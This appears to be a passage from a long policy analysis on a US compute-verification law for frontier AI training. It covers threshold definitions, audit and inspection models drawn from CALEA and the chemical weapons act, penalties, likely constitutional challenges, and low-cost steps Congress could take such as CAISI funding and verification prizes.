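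A developer might also train a very large teacher in secret, never release it, and sell only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos observe that stopping this depends on whether regulators check for unreleased models. Verification of chip use would help, because training the teacher takes chips even if it is never released. It would help less if the teacher belonged to another company and the developer had collected its answers over the internet, so declarations should name the teachers.

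Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell training from inference. The model attempts a task many times, software or people score the attempts, and training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is technically inference, but its purpose is to improve the model. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations to adjust a model and 8 × 10^25 to generate attempts. The run totals 1.2 × 10^26 operations and exceeds the threshold if both count, but falls well below it if only the adjustments do. An auditor who correctly recorded the attempts as inference could therefore leave two-thirds of the run's computation out of the training total.

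A US law could borrow wording from the EU's recital, which counts activities intended to improve a model before deployment, including generating artificial training data. That wording would probably cover these attempts. The law could also cover improvements after deployment, since a developer may keep training a model that is already on sale. Reuse of earlier models is another complication because it can reduce the training a new system needs. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an experiment in which a system that learned from already trained ones needed nearly ten times fewer steps to match one trained from scratch.

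Developers can also enlarge a trained model by adding new, untrained parts, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20% to 76% of the compute. Or they can let a finished model use more compute for each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^26 if it used a thousand times the normal compute per request. They would count the extra compute as if it were training compute, but they accept that using more compute per answer is an expensive way to avoid a threshold and that regulators would have trouble monitoring it.

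These adjustments are too uncertain to write into a statute one by one. Congress could define training compute as all the compute used to create or improve a model, plus the compute used to train any model it started from. The agency could then set allowances for minor fine-tuning and lower thresholds for distilled or enlarged models. Extra compute used to generate each answer would be better handled separately, because it depends on how people use a model after training.

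### Are compute thresholds worth keeping?

Some critics think compute would remain a poor measure of risk however the thresholds were revised. A small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a much larger chatbot. Pistillo and Villalobos quote Sandra Wachter, a law professor, who argues that thresholds encourage developers to get below them without making their models safer. They also quote Governor Newsom's veto message on SB 1047, in which he asked whether regulation should look at a system's actual risks regardless of its cost and the number of computations.

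These are strong objections to treating 10^26 operations as the point where a model becomes dangerous, but weaker ones to using it to decide whose records to inspect. A developer can estimate a run's compute before training, but not how the model will perform on safety tests. Inspectors using this threshold would miss some dangerous small models.

A verification law could therefore use compute to decide which companies must prove how they used their chips, and leave other laws to decide which models need safety tests. The critics would have a stronger argument if Congress later used the same compute threshold to forbid training, because a mistake would cost a developer much more than an audit.

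### A named technique or a required result?

Congress could write a particular technique into the law, such as a network tap on every large cluster. Companies would know what to buy, inspectors would know what to look for, and a reluctant agency would have less room to weaken the requirement. But the technique might not work, or a better one might appear after Congress had moved on to other matters.

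Location tracking suggests how quickly this could happen. In mid-2025, Barnett and colleagues gave secure hardware-based location tracking their lowest grade, meaning it lacked even a working prototype. A law passed then requiring such hardware would have made no allowance for software like NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, which is less secure but was usable much sooner.

The alternative is a performance standard, which sets the required result and lets an agency approve ways of proving it. The law might require an operator to show that its chips performed no more than 10^25 unexplained operations in any 12 months. At the assumed H100 rate, that is about 6.9 million chip-hours. The developer with 32,000 chips could leave 2.5% of its annual chip-hours unexplained, but a company with 500,000 chips could leave only 0.16%.

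An absolute limit like this doesn't loosen as companies buy more chips, as a percentage would. However, nobody has shown that auditors can account for a fleet of 500,000 chips to within 0.16%. The agency would probably have to start with a looser limit for the largest companies and tighten it as methods improved. Congress should set the final limit and a date for reaching it, or the looser one could become permanent.

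The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) uses a performance standard. Its main provision, *47 USC 1002* (OpenJurist), requires telephone companies to make sure their equipment can isolate a customer's communications and let the government intercept them under a court order, without intercepting anyone else's.

The details come from technical standards. Under *Title 47* of the U.S. Code, a telephone company that follows a published industry standard counts as complying with the law, which is called a safe harbour. If industry groups fail to write a standard, or someone thinks theirs is inadequate, the Federal Communications Commission can set one. Companies must comply even if no standard exists, but the commission can extend the deadline by up to two years where available technology can't meet the requirements.

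CALEA also requires equipment makers to offer telephone companies the features they need in a reasonable time and at a reasonable charge, as the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General explains in *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. A chip-use law would need to put a similar duty on chip designers. Otherwise, a data centre might have to prove something that its chips can't record, and the chip designer would have no obligation to help.

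A court could not make a telephone company modify equipment installed by 1 January 1995 unless the government paid or the company had since replaced or significantly upgraded the equipment. A similar exemption would let data centres keep chips they had just bought. But a training run can use old chips, so Congress should exempt them only from requirements for new hardware features and still include them in the registry and the audits.

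The comparison with CALEA breaks down because a telephone company helps the police investigate a customer, while an AI developer would be giving evidence about itself. If developers wrote the standard, they would be setting their own test, and a company that passed would be safe from penalties even if the test missed a hidden training run. A government agency should write the standard instead, have independent specialists try to cheat the approved verification methods, and withdraw approval from any they defeat.

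CALEA's exception for what companies can't reasonably achieve would also be risky in a law on chip use. Several ways of checking chip use are still experimental, so a company could plausibly claim that none was ready. The law should therefore require records and embedded auditors, which can both be used now, whenever an operator can't meet the standard by other means.

### Who would do the checking?

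Government inspectors have legal authority and don't need to please the company, but an agency would struggle to match what companies pay people who understand frontier data centres. Private audit firms could hire these people more easily. But if developers choose and pay the auditors, an auditor who reports too many problems may lose the contract. The FRONTIER Act would have the government license private auditors, which helps with competence but only partly with independence.

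One workable arrangement would be for the agency to assign private auditors to companies and collect the fees itself. Officials would approve the methods, repeat a few audits and take over when a company refused to cooperate. The law should also give employees a protected way to tell inspectors about hidden chips or false logs. Barnett and colleagues rate whistleblower channels as ready now and in-house auditors as needing more work.

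In the Commerce Department, CAISI has more experience with AI models, but BIS has more experience with enforcement. LawAI points out that BIS already runs a licensing system for chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An executive order also lets the Commerce Secretary obtain warrants for inspections under the act that implements that treaty. BIS could handle registration and inspections while CAISI set technical standards, although companies would need one office to answer their questions.

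### How would inspectors get in?

The chemical weapons act allows inspectors to enter a site without the owner's consent, even if they don't suspect a violation. Under *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, officials must first ask for consent, which the owner can refuse for any reason. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials ask a judge for an administrative warrant. The judge must issue it promptly if a sworn statement shows, among other things, that the site has a duty to report its chemicals, that the inspectorate chose it by the agreed procedure, and that the visit would stay within the annual limits.

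A "challenge" inspection, which one country requests at a site in another, has to meet a higher standard. If the owner refuses consent, officials need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause that someone has broken the law. An AI law could use the same two standards. Routine warrants would cover registered data centres, and inspectors who suspected that a site was an unregistered data centre would have to show a judge their evidence.

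The act's limits on inspections would suit AI poorly. Many types of chemical plant can have only one routine inspection a year, and for some types the limit is 20 inspections nationwide. A developer with 32,000 chips could complete a 10^26-operation training run in about three months, between annual visits. Inspectors would need to come more often, or have records that the company can't alter undetected between visits.

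The law should require operators to keep job records, power readings and fingerprints of network traffic for several years. Otherwise, an inspector with a valid warrant might find no evidence of a finished training run, because the company can move the model and delete the logs. A chemical plant, by contrast, may leave residues that inspectors can sample long after production.

The chemical weapons act lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Data centres that do classified government work would probably need a similar exception. But if the accounts left out classified jobs entirely, a company could hide commercial training by calling it classified. Officials with security clearances should confirm how many chip-hours the classified jobs used, even if the ordinary auditors never learn what the jobs were.

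### Protecting secrets and users

Inspectors at a chemical plant can examine almost anything related to compliance, but the U.S. Code normally puts several kinds of data off limits, including prices, personnel files and research. The research exclusion would defeat an AI inspection, because the code for a training run is research and may be the best evidence of what the chips were doing.

The rules for chemical samples are a better model. The owner can decide whether its own staff or the inspectors take a sample, and nobody may send it abroad for analysis. An AI law could likewise let inspectors examine code and rerun jobs inside the company's secure facility, but forbid them to take the material away. They would leave with the chip-hour totals and the result of each check.

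The chemical weapons act also exempts confidential business information from public-records requests. An official who deliberately leaks it can go to prison for up to five years. If the government wants to publish it in the national interest, it must usually give the company 30 days' notice and hear any objection. The U.S. Code also lets companies seek compensation from the United States if an international inspector's actions amount to taking their property. Developers would have good reason to ask for these protections, since a stolen model could be worth far more than a chemical recipe.

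The act bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies from joining inspections, presumably so that a visit about weapons does not turn into a search for other offences. But it also lets the government share what inspectors learn with agencies that enforce any other law. An AI company might fear that an audit of its chips would lead to a copyright or tax case. Congress would probably get more cooperation if it restricted sharing to evidence of serious crimes and violations of the verification law.

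The act gives little guidance on user data, because chemical plants do not hold millions of people's private conversations. CALEA is more helpful. It requires any standards the Federal Communications Commission sets to protect communications that the government has no authority to intercept, and it requires a telephone company employee to take part in starting each interception on the company's premises. A random check of chip use might require inspectors to rerun a real conversation, so the law should keep the text inside the secure facility and forbid officials to use it against the user.

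### Penalties that a large developer would notice

The U.S. Code sets a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for obstructing a chemical weapons inspection. Under the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, each day of obstruction is a separate violation. At that rate, a developer that kept inspectors out for a 90-day training run would owe at most $2.25 million. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate that a 10^26 FLOP training run costs about $100 million, so the fine would add about 2% to the cost.

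A fine set as a share of worldwide revenue, as in the EU's law, would be harder to ignore. It might be too harsh a penalty for filing a form late, so the law should separate honest mistakes from deliberate ones. The chemical weapons act makes it an offence to wilfully refuse to keep records, submit reports or allow access to them. An AI law would need these offences and one for tampering with meters or taps. It could also require a senior executive to sign each declaration and be personally answerable if it is false.

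Some companies may refuse an audit because they would rather be penalized for obstruction than admit to a hidden training run. Baker and colleagues note that refusal to cooperate could count as a sign of a real violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The law could similarly presume that unexplained chip hours went into undeclared training unless the company proved otherwise. Logs sometimes fail for innocent reasons, so the company should first have a chance to explain the gap or submit to extra checks.

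### Keeping the law current and paid for

If frontier training compute keeps doubling every six months, the largest run in two years will use 16 times as much compute as today's largest. A fixed threshold would then cover many runs well below the frontier. But more efficient training lets developers build an equally capable model with less compute, so a fixed threshold could also miss some capable models. The agency may therefore need to raise the threshold at some times and lower it at others.

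Bills and laws differ on who can update their definitions and thresholds. SB 1047 would have let a California agency change the bill's definitions from January 2027, and the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU act has no formula for updating the threshold automatically, and cites a proposal to raise it to 10^26 operations, with regular reviews. A formula would be predictable, but it could not account for a breakthrough in training methods.

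Congress could set the first threshold and let the agency adjust it each year within a stated range, after public comment. Congress would have to vote on larger changes. The agency would also need some power to add new types of chip quickly, because a company could otherwise design one that fell just outside the definition.

These requirements need not cost much. BIS expected about 15 companies to report under its 2024 proposal. Assuming each company had six full-time auditors, at $300,000 per auditor a year, the total would be $27 million a year, or $1.8 million per company. Sensors, secure facilities and government staff would add to that. Fees on the largest operators could cover most of the cost and would protect inspections from annual budget disputes, but Congress should fund the first year, before the registry shows whom to charge.

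The duties could begin in stages. CALEA gave telephone companies four years to build new capabilities, but registering chips needs far less time because companies already list them for insurance and accounting. Registration could start within a few months and audits soon afterwards. Any requirement for new hardware could take effect only after successful tests.

Supporters may have to accept an expiry date to win votes, and an expiry date would force Congress to review whether the system had worked. To limit the damage if renewal came late, Congress could make the record-keeping duty last two years longer than the inspections. If it later renewed the law, auditors could check what the chips had done while there were no inspections.

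## Would a verification law survive in court?

Courts could strike down some of the provisions in the last section. Companies would probably sue early and ask for a preliminary injunction, which stops officials from enforcing a law while the case continues. A duty to report chip-hours looks fairly safe. A right of entry for auditors is safe if a judge can review it, but an order to install government-specified hardware raises questions that no court has settled.

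Nobody challenged the 2023 reporting order in court before President Trump revoked it, so lawyers have to argue from cases about other industries, including junkyards, hotels, pesticides and raisins. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student note in a Harvard law journal, considers searches and compelled speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) studies laws that would license AI models or classify research, which go further than verification. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published it, says the subject is outside its team's expertise and calls the analysis a starting point.

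### Entering a data centre without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of business premises as well as homes, but "closely regulated" industries can be inspected without a warrant under some conditions. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen car parts, which a state law had authorized. The Court held that such inspections are reasonable only if the government has a substantial interest, it needs to inspect without warrants, and the statute limits inspectors' discretion closely enough to substitute for a warrant.

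An AI law might meet those conditions, but the industry would first have to count as closely regulated. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. The case concerned a city rule requiring hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, with up to six months in jail for refusing. Five justices struck it down because hotel owners could not get a neutral review of the demand before being punished. Hotels were not among the four industries, even though governments have regulated them for far longer than AI training, so it would be unwise to rely on *Burger*.

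Losing the exception would hinder inspectors only slightly. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court required warrants for workplace safety inspections but did not require officials to suspect a violation. Officials could instead show that they had chosen the site under a neutral plan, and a judge could approve the visit without telling the owner. The chemical weapons act uses a similar procedure. *Patel* suggests that a subpoena is enough to obtain records if the company can contest it before being punished.

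Congress probably couldn't avoid Fourth Amendment rules by sending private auditors. As Lu explains, a private party can become a government agent for Fourth Amendment purposes. Some appeals courts ask whether the government compelled the search, while others look at the searcher's motives. An auditor who examines a company's records because a statute requires it, and who reports to an agency, would probably count as an agent under either test.

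A warrant for a single visit does not easily cover an auditor who works on site all year. The statute should therefore list the records and rooms the auditor may see and let the company take objections to a judge.

### Cloud customers and their data

A cloud company's customers could bring their own Fourth Amendment claims. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no protected privacy in the numbers they dial, because they share those numbers with the telephone company. Lu concludes that the same rule probably covers usage logs and payment records but probably not encrypted data. She relies on newer cases in which the Court protected the contents and location records of mobile phones.

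Orin Kerr, a law professor, has argued that encryption cannot create a right to privacy, because it resembles writing in code or a foreign language. Others reply that a strong encryption key works more like a lock, since nobody can guess it. How courts settle this disagreement matters little for chip-hour totals, but it could determine whether inspectors may rerun a customer's work.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether officials may open files without a warrant when a company's software has flagged them but no employee has viewed them. Two have held that doing so goes beyond the company's search, and two have allowed it. Those cases involved images of child sexual abuse, but the same argument could apply if a monitor automatically flagged a customer's computing job. Keeping reruns inside a secure facility would help, and the statute should also require a warrant before an official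 reads a job's contents.

### Are compute reports compelled speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising, the government can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if this isn't unduly burdensome. Other rules face harder tests. Intermediate scrutiny requires a close connection to an important public interest. Strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule.

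Lu expects that a duty to report the time and size of a training run would pass the *Zauderer* test. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to judge whether a customer's model could help with cyberattacks. That duty would be riskier because the company would have to give an opinion. It might also have to inspect encrypted data to form one.

A ruling of 9 November 2026 supports this distinction. In *U.S. Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered two state climate disclosure laws. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California's Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements*, the court let California keep requiring large companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. It applied intermediate scrutiny, a stricter test than Lu expected for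 routine reports, and the reporting requirement still passed at this early stage.

The court blocked a requirement that companies report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, and a separate law on climate risks. It said companies might lack direct access to other firms' figures and have to rely on estimates. A developer's own chip-hours resemble its own emissions, but the compute another company used to train a model the developer later built on is closer to a supplier's emissions. A verification law would be safer if each company reported its own compute and named any outside model it started from, and the agency added up the totals.

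California's laws require public reports, partly for investors' benefit. A federal law that kept reports confidential would do less harm to companies, but the government could no longer argue that the reports help investors or consumers. It would need a different justification, presumably national security.

A second case is still undecided. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) says the complaint previews constitutional arguments that could return in other cases. In March a district judge refused a preliminary injunction. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the judge treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate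 scrutiny, and that xAI came closest to winning on this First Amendment claim.

Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of xAI's appeal on 18 November and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). If California wins, a duty to report chip-hours should be even safer, because a compute total reveals less about a model than a description of its data does. If xAI wins, Congress could still argue that reporting a compute total is different from describing training data.

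### Is training a model protected speech?

Some lawyers would give developers much broader First Amendment protection. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Bartholdi (2026) argues that choosing a model's training data, goals and guardrails is editorial control. The argument rests on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court recognised that social media companies make protected choices when they select and arrange posts.

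Mark and Scher accept part of this. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them. They doubt that it protects a model's weights, since nobody exchanges ideas by reading trillions of numbers. But they point out that the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, and they advise lawmakers to assume a high level of protection.

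A verification law can largely avoid the free-speech dispute if it is based on the number of operations used in training, regardless of the model's output. Even if training were speech, courts would probably apply only intermediate scrutiny to such a law. Mark and Scher cite several cases in which courts upheld rules aimed at what software does, including one that required sellers of automated trading advice to register with a regulator.

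A verification law would face more legal risk if developers needed permission for a training run instead of only having to report it. Mark and Scher say that a licensing scheme for AI would be an "administrative prior restraint", an official check on speech before it happens. To survive in court, it would normally need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. The advance declarations proposed in the last section could become a form of licensing if a developer had to wait for inspectors to fit a sensor before starting a run. To avoid this, the statute should let the run begin when the notice period ends, even if no inspector has come.

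Inspection fees could also be challenged in court. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper that fell mainly on a few large newspapers. If training counts as speech, the few developers paying for inspections might argue that the fees single them out in the same way. A fee based on the cost of inspecting each company would be easier to defend than a general levy on the largest ones.

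### Can the government make companies build the monitor?

In 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to write software that would bypass the security of a terrorism suspect's iPhone. Apple objected, partly by arguing that forcing it to write code would be compelled speech. The FBI then opened the phone another way, so no court fully resolved the question.

Lu argues that making cloud companies write decryption tools would probably be compelled speech. These companies promise customers that nobody else can read their data, and a backdoor would force them to contradict that promise in code. She thinks such an order would fail strict scrutiny because it would expose many customers to catch a few. Other scholars answer that the First Amendment doesn't cover code that merely makes a machine work.

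A law requiring chips to count their own operations would be much easier to defend in court, because nobody has to decrypt anything. Lu recommends such on-chip tools and thinks courts may find them less burdensome. The wiretapping law CALEA also offers some support, as it has for three decades required telephone companies to build surveillance features into their networks.

*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) mostly raises questions for lawmakers and does not predict how courts would rule. It recommends that firmware collect only a few critical facts, such as whether a training run has passed a compute threshold, and not the training data. It also suggests taking snapshots of the model's weights, which seems unwise because the weights may be the most valuable thing a developer owns. A hash of the weights would reveal far less.

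The closest precedent for a mandatory meter is in trucking. Federal rules require many lorries to carry electronic devices that record driving hours, and in 2016 an appeals court rejected a Fourth Amendment challenge to this requirement. But the court relied on trucking being a closely regulated industry, and the government can't count on courts treating AI as one. Reading a meter inside a data centre would need the same warrant or subpoena procedure as an audit.

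### Secrets and equipment as property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) applied this to trade secrets. Monsanto had given the government research data to get its pesticides approved, and a later law allowed officials to disclose some of it. The Supreme Court held that the data was property, but that disclosure could be a taking only if Monsanto had reasonably expected secrecy. Monsanto had that expectation for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when federal law promised confidentiality.

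A promise of confidentiality in an AI law would therefore be hard to withdraw. If Congress later published the reports, it might owe developers compensation. Congress could keep some freedom to publish by stating from the start when officials may do so, as the chemical weapons act does.

The government also argued in *Monsanto* that companies had accepted disclosure in return for permission to sell pesticides. That argument has been weaker since *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special benefit from the government. Developers would say that running their own computers is not a special benefit either. Confidential reporting largely avoids this problem because the government would not disclose developers' trade secrets.

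xAI's property claim failed at the first stage for a more practical reason. The judge accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but xAI had described its own too vaguely, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) recounts. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty. It also warns that AB 2013 covers systems built before the law existed, whose developers had no notice that they would have to disclose anything. A compute law that asked about past training runs would invite the same complaint, so Congress should keep those answers confidential and limit them to what the first register needs.

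Courts apply a stricter rule to physical equipment. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Court held that a state law allowing a cable company to fix a small box and wires to a building was a taking, however little space they used. An inspector's meter bolted into a data centre looks similar. The Court suggested that the answer might differ if the landlord owned the installation. Congress could require companies to buy and own meters that meet a government standard, but inspectors would trust those less than their own. A practical answer is for the company to own the meter and the inspector to seal it. The government could also pay for the space, since the rent for a shelf in a server room would be small.

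Requiring companies to admit auditors is less of a problem. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California's rule giving union organisers a right to enter farms was a taking, but said that ordinary health and safety inspections generally are not. A law requiring a device that could permanently disable a company's chips would be much harder to defend, especially if the device disabled them by mistake.

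### How much can Congress hand over?

Congress can let an agency fill in details if the statute gives it an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (June 2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme by six votes to three under this test. It also approved the role of a private company that estimates how much money the programme needs, because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision.

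That is encouraging for private auditors, provided they only gather evidence and advise. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. More recently, appeals courts disagreed over a private authority that enforces horse-racing rules, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told them to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. The safest AI law would let auditors report unexplained chip-hours but leave any finding of a violation to the agency, which could reject the auditors' conclusions.

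In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a person accused of securities fraud has a right to a jury when the government seeks a civil fine. A large fine for a false compute declaration closely resembles a fine for fraud, so the agency should sue in federal court instead of imposing the fine itself. The proposed presumption that unexplained chip-hours went into training should apply only in civil cases, where the company can rebut it, because in a criminal trial the government has to prove every element of the offence.

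Mark and Scher consider due-process objections to a licensing regime negligible, though they advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. They are more concerned about delay. White House review of a major rule can take up to 90 days before the agency publishes a draft and another 90 before it publishes the final version. Public comment in between takes 30 to 60 days, or 180 for a complex rule. The process can therefore take up to eight months, or a year for a complex rule, and the compute used in frontier runs may quadruple in that time. Congress can exempt an agency from the White House review or set a shorter deadline, and should do so for the annual threshold update.

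### Why an old law is a weak foundation

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan that would have moved electricity generation away from coal. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

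The problem also affects emergency powers. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not allow the president to impose tariffs. Three justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Either approach would weaken a president's claim that the same act authorizes a domestic compute-monitoring system.

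Lawyers disagree about what the Defense Production Act would allow. LawAI found the main public arguments against the 2023 order legally dubious, including the claim that the act is only about production. Mark and Scher read the act mainly as a tool for increasing supplies, and think relying on it carries too high a risk of losing in court. But they acknowledge that its information-gathering power might cover reports of large training runs.

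A new statute avoids most of this if it names the powers it grants. It should explicitly allow the agency to require reports on domestic chip use, enter registered data centres, approve monitoring equipment and change the threshold within a stated range. Mark and Scher don't think Congress must spell out every policy, as long as the text clearly puts each one within the agency's authority. *Loper Bright* also leaves Congress free to give an agency discretion to define a term, so the statute should state that the agency defines "training compute".

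### Which duties are most exposed?

The outcomes in the table are a judgement from these cases, and the last row is the least certain.

| Duty | Main objections | Likely outcome | Drafting that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting compute totals | Compelled speech; lost trade secrets | Survives | Ask for the company's own figures, not opinions, and keep them confidential |
| Admitting an auditor | Warrantless search; too much power in private hands | Survives with review by a judge; vulnerable without it | Use warrants and subpoenas, and leave final decisions to the agency |
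| Installing specified hardware | Compelled code; occupation of property; access to customers' data | Depends on the device: an operation counter is much safer than a decryption tool or kill switch | Let companies own the equipment, limit what it reports, and offer compensation |

Congress should also write the law so that the other duties can survive if a court strikes one down. In the California climate case, the Ninth Circuit sent the emissions law back to a lower court to decide whether the blocked part could be separated from the rest. A severability clause, an instruction to judges to keep whatever remains valid, would reduce that uncertainty. Each duty must also be workable without the others. If the statute accepted only a sensor reading as proof that chips were doing inference, a ruling against the sensors would leave auditors with no proof they could accept.

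## What could Congress pass with little political will?

Some useful measures would avoid most of these constitutional questions because they would require little or nothing of companies that train models in the United States. They would mostly spend public money, train officials or reward people who report violations. They wouldn't let an inspector make a developer disclose its chip-hours, but they could make it easier to write and enforce a later law that does.

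Congress may have to settle for steps like these even after the elections. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majority in the Senate at 56 seats to 44, short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills. Existing bills also have little time left, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed by then.

The times in this table are rough judgements, except for the 120 days, which is a deadline in the bill.

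| Measure | What a later verification law would gain | When it could help | Duty on domestic developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test facilities and prizes | Methods that have survived attempts to cheat them | One to three years | None |
| Standards work at CAISI | Agreed ways to count operations and check claims | One to two years | None |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Practice in asking developers about their research | When CAISI signs its next testing agreement | Only for those that choose testing |
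| Whistleblower rewards | A reporting office and protection for informants | 120 days after enactment | No retaliation against informants |
| More BIS staff | People who can list chips and read job logs | About a year | None |
| Contract conditions | Working audits of some companies | As agencies sign or renew contracts | Only for contractors |
| Data-centre reports | A partial list of large sites | One to two years | Yes |

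### Test equipment and prizes

The most detailed plan is in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Six of its 23 recommendations are about verification technology. The Institute says that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on this technology. Equipment is also scarce. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and a good cluster for building prototypes perhaps tens of millions.

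The Institute wants CAISI and industry to lead a consortium that would set goals, fund technical teams and borrow hardware from AI companies and cloud providers. The consortium would offer small prizes for well-defined problems, such as using power readings to identify what kind of job a data centre ran. An earlier industry competition, ZPrize, paid out more than $4 million for faster cryptographic proofs. Average speed-ups ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, and speed-ups in one category reached 150 times. Gains like these would help make proofs of AI work practical.

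A larger contest would give each team a cluster of under one megawatt to run real AI jobs on. The teams would make mock agreements, for instance to do inference but no pre-training, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. If each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, one megawatt supports about 700 chips, compared with the 16 in Lucid's European project. The Institute accepts that even this contest would not reproduce what a leading intelligence service could do.

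The plan also includes a pilot data centre that combines the best methods, and research programmes at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Science Foundation. Much of this needs no new statute. A 2010 law already lets agencies run prize competitions with private money, and the foundation has allocated $1.5 billion over ten years to a programme that could support verification research. Congress would mainly have to pay for hardware and tell the agencies that verification is a priority.

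### CAISI's standards and its budget

A verification law would also need technical standards for how to count operations when a chip switches number formats, how closely a rerun must match the original, and how accurate a power meter must be. CAISI could publish voluntary standards now, and a later law could adopt the ones that worked. U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) has a title on voluntary standards, evaluation tools and testbeds, where an instruction to cover compute verification would fit naturally.

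CAISI has little money for this. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan, and says its British counterpart has almost six times as much. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 in June.

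Transformer explains that a House rule keeps bills funding CAISI within a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, currently $20 million a year. One $3 million rack would take 15% of that budget, and a proper test cluster could take all of it. The Institute recommends at least $84 million a year, more than four times the ceiling. The Science Committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding should perhaps be higher than even the proposed amendments would allow.

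A law that authorises spending does not provide the money, which Congress must appropriate separately. The fiscal year began on 1 October, but the spending bill that covers the Commerce Department was still a committee draft on 12 November (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice*, 2026).

Legal status may matter to CAISI as much as money. Transformer reports that the White House removed CAISI's new head in April after four days, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. A statute would make CAISI harder to sideline. Congress should also require it to publish the results of verification tests, including failures, since companies and lawmakers need to know which methods don't work.

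### Questions attached to voluntary testing

In August, Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. Whitesides' announcement, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, calls the bill a direct response to the July letter on pacing.

CAISI tests models before release under voluntary memorandums of understanding with developers. The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let it sign a new memorandum only if the developer agreed to answer questions about how much of the research behind the model was done by AI systems. CAISI could ask for figures the developer already keeps, an estimate of how much of this work had no human review, and the method used to make the estimate. CAISI would also have to test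 whether the model could do AI research on its own.

Harrigan's office stressed that participation would stay voluntary and that the bill creates no new mandates, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. The bill also provides no money. Its only firm restriction is that CAISI could not sign a testing agreement with a developer that refused to answer the questions. CAISI might then learn less about that developer than it does now.

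The bill would do little for compute verification as it stands. CAISI could probably ask what share of a company's chip-hours went to AI systems running experiments, but not how many total operations a training run used, and it could not audit the answer. A short amendment could add a question about chip-hours for each type of work. The replies would at least show Congress which figures developers already keep, so it could ask for those first in a later law.

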